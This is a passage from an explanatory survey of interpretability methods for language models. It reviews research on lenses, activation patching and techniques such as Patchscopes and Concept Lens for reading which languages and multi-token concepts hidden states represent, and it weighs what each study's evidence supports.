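| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 29–80% |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | two sets of English | 1–8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | two sets of Chinese | 2–10% |

The last two rows show that ordinary variation between passages explains little of the disagreement. English and Chinese versions of a linear lens related to the tuned lens also disagreed, on up to 94% of prompts at one layer of Qwen.

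On 39 of the 80 prompts for Qwen, the most frequent script across the layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. For these prompts, a researcher could have reported either language as the latent one by choosing the text used to fit the lens. The split was less common with 300 fitting passages, and it didn't appear when the expected answer was a number or a name with the same tokens in both languages.

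When one Chinese prompt asks Qwen for the capital of the UK, the English lens at layer 26 gives *London* and the Chinese lens gives 伦敦. He et al. broke each token's row in the unembedding matrix into features that several tokens share, and found that the same feature contributed most to both scores. Across all 80 prompts, the two lenses' top tokens differed 51% of the time at this layer, but the strongest feature was the same 75% of the time. The lenses therefore often agree on part of the meaning while disagreeing on the language.

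The plain logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so this result doesn't undermine the work on Llama-2 or the Japanese models. But it weakens a claim by Gurnee and colleagues, who took English tokens in Jacobian-lens readings of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English. A lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown Chinese tokens for the same states.

### What happens when researchers change the states?

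Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied language choice with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They looked for sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages, such as from Hindi into English, but badly between another, such as from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As controls, they also copied the state from a different sentence or an average over many sentences.

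In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state from a prompt that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output's overlap with the English reference translation jumped from about 8 to 28.5 on a 100-point scale. The rise was the same when the copied state came from a different sentence, so at this layer the state carried the choice of English but not the sentence's content.

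Content came next, at layer 17, where copying states from the same sentence began to work better than copying the controls. Accuracy also rose at that layer on Belebele questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another, from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 when the copied state came from the same question. With a state from a different question, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

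For most other target languages, the switch came later and worked less often. A state from a prompt asking for Chinese could turn at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, compared with 68% to 94% for switches to English. Two other models showed the same order:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
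| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column is less certain than the others because it comes from closely related language pairs, such as Norwegian and Swedish, where patching rarely changed the output language. In Gemma, patching changed the language in only 6% to 7% of cases at that depth. The switch to English was more gradual in Llama than in the other models.

Qian and Scherrer then applied the logit lens to the same Gemma prompts and found that the results largely matched those from patching. When the model translated from English into Norwegian, the total probability of tokens in Latin script was about 0.50 up to layer 15, then rose to 0.56 at layer 16 and 0.81 at layer 17. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or below until layer 23 and reached 0.38 at layer 24.

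The match for English is looser than these figures suggest, because Norwegian also uses Latin script. The probability of common English words that don't exist in Norwegian is a better sign of English. It was 0.012 at layer 16, peaked at 0.47 at layer 22, and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The lens therefore shows English in a run that ends in Norwegian, but most clearly several layers after the point where patching can switch the output to English.

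The patching shows that the model settles on English earlier than on most other languages. It doesn't directly show that a translation into Norwegian passes through English, because the copied states came from prompts that asked for English. The switch was similarly early when the target language was German. Qian and Scherrer therefore describe the default as English and other widely used languages in Latin script.

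Other work points to representations that several languages share. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, also used activation patching and found evidence for concept representations that don't depend on language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language, and broadly as they do in English. They think this suggests an English-centred path, but a path common to all languages would produce the same result.

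### Which claims survive?

The best-supported claim is that English words are easier to read than target-language words in the middle layers of models trained mainly on English. This holds for pairs of single-token words, and Bayazit and colleagues found it again in Llama-2. The English readings are also associated with a real difference in how these models choose a language, because patching can impose English at an earlier layer than most other languages.

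This tendency also fairly clearly depends on the training text. In several studies that used different scores, models trained on a more balanced mix of languages showed less English. Comparisons of the exact probabilities in Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp are less reliable, because their tokenizers differ. A model may favour whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language, but this needs to be tested on words that share no characters or openings across the languages.

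The claim that larger models work in the language of the prompt is plausible but unproven. The log ratio could favour the native language because of token counts or copying, and Schut and colleagues found frequent English readings in a model that Lim and colleagues classify as favouring the native language. Repeating the test with answers that have the same number of tokens in both languages, and with neither answer in the prompt, would remove most of the doubt.

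None of these studies establishes that a model first answers in English and then translates. The evidence fits at least as well with a representation that languages share but that lies closer to English words, especially since English steering vectors work better even when the output is in another language. A more direct test would remove whatever distinguishes *flower* from 花 in the middle layers while leaving the concept intact. If the model could still write 花, it wouldn't need the English word to do so.

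## Can a whole phrase be read from one hidden state?

Scoring *black hole* token by token draws on hidden states at two positions. Suppose we have only the hidden state at the end of the prompt and want to know whether it represents a black hole. We can't read this from the output step, because the unembedding matrix has a row for each token but none for *black hole*. We have to find the phrase without supplying any part of it, then show that it came from this one vector.

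A hidden state might contain a phrase because the model is about to write it, has just read it, or needs it to work out an answer. Early studies concentrated on the first two cases, which are easier to test because the text shows the right phrase.

### Does a state contain more than the next token?

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model continues with *New York City*. The state at *in* has to produce *New*, but it may also contain *York*. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. They fitted linear maps, similar to a tuned lens, that predict later tokens directly from the state. They also copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue from there. In another version, they replaced the words of that prompt with ten trained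 vectors. Here is how often each method matched the model's own continuation, using the best layer:

| Method | Next token | 1 token further | 2 further | 3 further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to a later final state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Copy into an ordinary prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Copy into a trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

Predicting the token after next from counts of which tokens follow which gave 20.1% accuracy, less than the trained prompt achieved, so the prompt clearly extracts some information from the hidden state. The prompt worked best with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the end of the network.

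However, when the copying methods predicted *York*, the input already contained *New*, as in teacher forcing. This help probably explains why the ordinary prompt did better on tokens further away. The linear maps had no such help, and their accuracy fell with distance. The test also used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

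### What remains of a word the model has just read?

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens for Llama-2 7B and split them into several tokens, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with every token's embedding. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases, so the model had put the word back together from its pieces.

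Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no embeddings of their own to compare with a hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words with a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice, putting the hidden state of the word's last piece where the word should be. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it could not do so from any layer's state.

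A model seems to lose information about individual tokens as it combines them into a word or name. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and the tokens before it from a single hidden state. In the early layers of Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as *Star Wars*, but not at other positions. They suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

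This fits the repetition experiment if the state identifies a word without encoding its individual tokens, and the model can still produce those tokens when prompted. But a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly. Erasure also detects whole words poorly. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units, they recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

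#### Entity Lens

Names are a useful test because they have a definite spelling and often span several tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gave the model the state at a name's last token as input, together with one trained vector that acts as an instruction to write the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Phi-2, one of the best, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the state doesn't simply keep a record of recent tokens.

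When Phi-2 was also given the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names, so for many names the model seems to rely on the text rather than on a complete copy in the last state. A name's frequency in a large body of training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

The same trained vector can be applied to any hidden state, a method Morand and colleagues call the Entity Lens. In the upper layers of Phi-2, for the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the lens gave *Paris* at *Lights* and *Eiffel Tower* at *landmark*, though neither name is in the text. But the vector always prompts the model for a name, so the lens tends to produce one whether or not the state contains one. For example, at *The*, before the first layer, it gave *U.S. News & World Report*.

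### Can the model describe its own state?

The repetition prompt is one case of a more general method called *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). We run the model on a source prompt and save one hidden state. We then run it on a target prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The colour of x is", replace the placeholder's state with the saved one, and let the model continue the text. The logit lens is the case where we put the saved state into the last layer, so that only the output step remains. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also uses a model's ability to generate text to explain its own hidden states.

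These methods can produce phrases of any length and don't need a list of phrases. But a language model can write something plausible about almost anything, including things the saved state doesn't contain.

*Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used unusual descriptions to demonstrate the problem. They told a model that some broccoli was purple, took the state at *broccoli*, and copied it into a question about whether x was green or purple. The model answered *green*. For objects with a strongly expected colour, four models gave the colour from the source prompt only 23% to 48% of the time, even though the question named both options. Faithfulness was 12% to 28% lower for these objects than for those without a strongly expected colour.

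They also proposed a correction. The model answers the question twice, once with the copied state and once with the plain word *broccoli*. The second run shows what the model expects of broccoli in general, and the correction subtracts its logits:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the state − α × logit with the plain word

Suppose the copied state gives *green* a logit of 3 and *purple* a logit of 2, while the plain word gives *green* 4 and *purple* 1. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 2 for *green* and 3 for *purple*, so the answer changes from *green* to *purple*. On the colour questions, the correction raised Llama 3 8B's score from 23% to 56%.

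In all of these tests, however, the right answer was the less expected one. A correction that simply penalised familiar answers would also have scored well, even if it wrongly changed "green broccoli" to "purple broccoli". A fair test would include some cases where the expected answer is right.

### Can each phrase have its own direction?

The J-lens has a direction for every token. A similar direction for a proposed phrase, such as *black hole*, would let us check the phrase against the hidden state instead of relying on the model's description.

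The simplest approach is to average the directions for *black* and *hole*, but an average ignores order. If *black* is (1, 0) and *hole* is (0, 1), both *black hole* and *hole black* become (0.5, 0.5). When Morand and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a name's tokens, the model decoded *ITALY* as *YALIT*. Averages of hidden states from higher layers can preserve some of the order, because each state depends on the tokens before it.

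#### Template Lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the J-lens, avoid combining tokens at all. Their Template Lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that would naturally continue with w but stop just before it. The researchers run the model on the passages and average the states at the end, which gives μ(w). They then calculate a direction:

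t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the influence of numbers in the state that vary a lot regardless of the word. Suppose μ(w) − μ is (10, 2) for *photosynthesis*, and that across all passages the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. If the two vary independently and we ignore λ, the direction is (0.1, 2), so it depends almost entirely on the second number.

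In a question that required *photosynthesis* as an unstated step, the J-lens could show only *phot*, while the Template Lens showed the whole word. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the Template Lens's direction for *Tchaikovsky* with its direction for *Beethoven*, the model's answer changed from Russian to German. Replacing the directions for the names' first tokens didn't have this effect.

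The Template Lens can find only words on its list, and adding a word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept. A few irrelevant words also appeared in so many readings that the researchers removed them from the list.

#### Oracle Lens

Gurnee and colleagues trained two more models to go beyond a fixed list. One converts any phrase into a direction like those of the Template Lens. The other, called the oracle, receives a hidden state and writes several phrases to describe it. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of the phrases' directions comes close to the original state. Unlike Patchscopes, this method, called the Oracle Lens, therefore checks its descriptions against the state during training.

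The researchers tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5. The oracle's phrases for an indentation in some faulty code included *delete keys while iterating*, which identifies the bug. When the model continued the text from the same position, it just wrote the next line of code. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the hidden states, after the same adjustment for covariance. Some of the remaining variation may have nothing to do with concepts the model could put into words.

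### How does Concept Lens find "black hole"?

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which needs neither a fixed list nor extra trained models. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is *event horizon*, and the unstated step towards it is *black hole*. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks the token *black* eighth, but that token could also begin *black coffee*.

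The method first proposes candidate phrases. It takes up to 60 starting tokens from the top 100 in the J-lens reading. For each one, it gives the model the original prompt, followed by a statement that the reader "will think a concept" and then the starting token. The model completes the phrase, so *black* can become *black hole*. After removing duplicates and fragments, the method keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

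It then derives a vector for each candidate from a new prompt, which doesn't include the question about gravity. This prompt tells the model to remember the concept *black hole*, then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The method reads the hidden states during the sentence about Paris, where some trace of the concept remains. To remove what comes from the sentence itself, it subtracts the average state at each position over 300 other concepts. A weighted average of the remainders gives the candidate's vector:

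v = Σ αₜ (hₜ − μₜ)

Here hₜ is the state at position t, μₜ is the average state there, and the weights αₜ add up to 1. The model processes the candidate's tokens in order, so *black hole* and *hole black* can have different vectors.

Finally, the method measures how closely each vector's direction matches that of the original state. Suppose we use only one position, where the average state is (4, 1). The state is (5, 4) after *black hole* and (7, 1) after *black coffee*, so subtracting the average gives the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 0). If the original state is (1, 2), its cosine similarity is 0.99 with *black hole* and 0.45 with *black coffee*. The full method passes the vectors and the original state through the J-lens matrix and the final normalisation before comparing them. It scores single tokens by the same rule, so it ranks *black hole* against the whole vocabulary.

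To test the vectors against a known answer, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, such as *airport* into *air* and *port*, and derived a vector for each word from its pieces. This vector was closer to the original word's J-lens direction than to any of the other 499 words' directions in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the pieces' directions instead gave the right word in at most 66.8% of cases.

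#### How often does it succeed?

The main test used 2,400 prompts on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt requires an unstated concept of two to four tokens. A success means that the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a range chosen in advance for each model. The researchers ran Concept Lens with both the J-lens and the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. They gave the Template Lens a larger list of 38,400 phrases. These are the average success rates:

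| Condition | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method has to find the concept | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% |
| Researchers add the concept to the candidates | 89.0% | 89.9% | 74.0% |

Most failures therefore come from not proposing the right phrase. The Template Lens is limited in the same way, because even its larger list contained only 25.7% of the concepts.

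The ranges cover 26 to 52 layers, so each prompt offers dozens of chances to succeed. A random ranking with the same number of chances succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, so luck doesn't explain the results. But the rates don't show how often a particular hidden state yields the phrase. In Qwen3.6-27B, at layer 44 alone, Concept Lens found the concept for 1.1% of prompts with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens, and the Oracle Lens mentioned it for 2.2%. This layer lies just below the ones where the J-lens most often shows a concept's first token, so a better choice would probably have raised these figures. Still, a researcher who examines one state should expect far less than 54.5%.

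Prompt wording also matters. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three ways, each ending with a request to give only the answer. With the J-lens, Concept Lens succeeded on at most 4.2% of the rewritten prompts in Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% on the original set. Gemma 3 12B did somewhat better with the new wording. The researchers suggest that Qwen may not reliably form the intermediate concept with these prompts, but the lens could also be missing it.

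In return, Concept Lens takes little compute to prepare. Once a J-lens exists, preparing the method for Qwen3.6-27B takes about 0.1 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The researchers estimate that an Oracle Lens takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer.

### Does the phrase come from the state or the prompt?

The model that proposes candidates is given the prompt, so it can infer *black hole* from that alone. When the researchers removed the J-lens or R-lens clues and asked for concepts from the prompt alone, the candidates included the right one for 43% to 71% of prompts. On Qwen3.6-27B, this worked better than using the clues. A concept's presence among the candidates is therefore weak evidence of what the hidden state contains.

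The evidence has to come from the scores. Each candidate's vector depends only on the candidate's own text, and the score doesn't include the probability the model assigned to the phrase when proposing it. The original prompt can therefore affect a given candidate's score only through the hidden state.

#### Changing the state

To check that the state matters, the researchers took pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of different concepts and swapped in the other prompt's state, keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed. The concept ranked in the top ten, among all candidates and vocabulary tokens, for 61% to 87% of prompts with their own state and 1% to 10% with the other prompt's state. The researchers used one layer per model, chosen because concepts were easy to read there, and tested only pairs for which the method had already proposed both concepts.

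This rules out the possibility that the method just favours plausible phrases regardless of the state. But a state that represented only a general topic, such as astronomy, could also pass the test if the paired prompt was about something else. When the correct concept competed only with the other candidates (at most 50), it ranked in the top ten for 61% to 88% of prompts but first for only 5% to 13%. Some of the phrases ranked above it may have been legitimate, such as the final answer or another name for the same thing. Even so, the scores seem better at narrowing down the candidates than at identifying the exact phrase.

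Pairs of concepts that share a first token provide a stricter test of the wording. Of 37 such pairs, the method chose the right concept for both prompts in 19 to 26, depending on the model. Guessing would get about nine. The vectors therefore contain more than the first token, though they often fail to separate the two phrases. Testing concepts with similar meanings, such as *black hole* and *neutron star*, would be more informative.

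The researchers also tested how much the hidden state adds to what the prompt already reveals. They ranked candidates by the model's average log probability for their tokens, given the prompt, which requires no intermediate state. When the right concept was among the candidates, this ranking put it in the top ten for 71% to 88% of prompts, compared with 85% to 98% for Concept Lens with the R-lens. In the two largest models, the gap was less than four percentage points, and Concept Lens had the advantage of using its best layer. A good ranking is weak evidence that the method has read the state, because the prompt alone is often enough to produce one. The experiment with exchanged states is much better evidence.

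#### Changing the concept

The researchers then tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. For each prompt, they removed the required concept's direction from the hidden states and added the paired concept's direction, at several layers and the last positions of the prompt. If the model does use it, the answer should change to the one for the paired prompt, as in the J-lens swaps.

Across the J-lens and R-lens versions, the paired answer entered the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials. It entered while the original answer dropped out in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with 1% to 10% for the Template Lens and at most 1.6% for random directions. Success was highest in Llama 3.3 70B and lowest in Qwen3.6-27B.

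Adding a concept's direction shows that the later layers respond to it as they would to that concept. It doesn't show that the original state contained the concept the lens reported, because the researchers added the new one themselves. Removing the original concept's direction is more relevant to that claim. When the researchers did this without adding another direction, the original answer stayed in the top ten in only 30% to 43% of trials. The paired answer rarely appeared, as we would expect if the removal took out the concept the answer depended on and nothing replaced it.

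But the random directions served only as a control for adding, so we don't know how much damage removing some other direction would do. Removing the *neutron star* direction on the prompt about black holes would be a good comparison. If the model could still answer *event horizon* after that, but not after the *black hole* direction was removed, the state would very likely contain the phrase itself and not just its topic.
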